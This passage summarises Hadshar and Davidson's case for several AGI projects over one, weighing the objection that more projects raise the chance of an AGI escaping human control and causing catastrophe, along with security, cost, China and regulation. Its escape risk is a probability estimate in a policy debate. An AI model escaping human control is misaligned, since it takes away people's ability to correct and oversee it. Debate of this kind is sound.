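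The strongest reply to Hadshar and Davidson is that more projects create more chances for developers to lose control of AI. Suppose each of five projects has a 5 per cent chance of building an AGI that escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one project does so is 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single project. The difference would be smaller in practice, because projects that use similar methods would tend to fail together. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent and acknowledge that a much higher estimate could outweigh their concerns about power.

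Critics can also argue that several projects are only as secure as the weakest, since a thief needs to steal from only one. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could provide or require good security at all of them, though they admit they are not security experts.

Another reply is that training is becoming so expensive that the industry will end up with one project anyway. Hadshar and Davidson answer that high costs reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, a second developer could split the revenue and still make a profit. Competition law also makes monopolies harder to form.

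In their assessment, China remains free to compete. A worldwide monopoly would remove the race with China, one of their main uncertainties, but would concentrate power even further. It would also require foreign inspections, sanctions and possibly force, which a purely Western project could avoid.

The case for several projects depends heavily on regulation, which President Trump has ruled out at the federal level. That makes well-regulated competition less likely for now, but it does not make a single project safer, because the same government would probably have to run or supervise it. A government that could not regulate five AI companies would probably also struggle to control one with no competitors. Hadshar and Davidson think that how well the government designs either system matters more than the number of projects.
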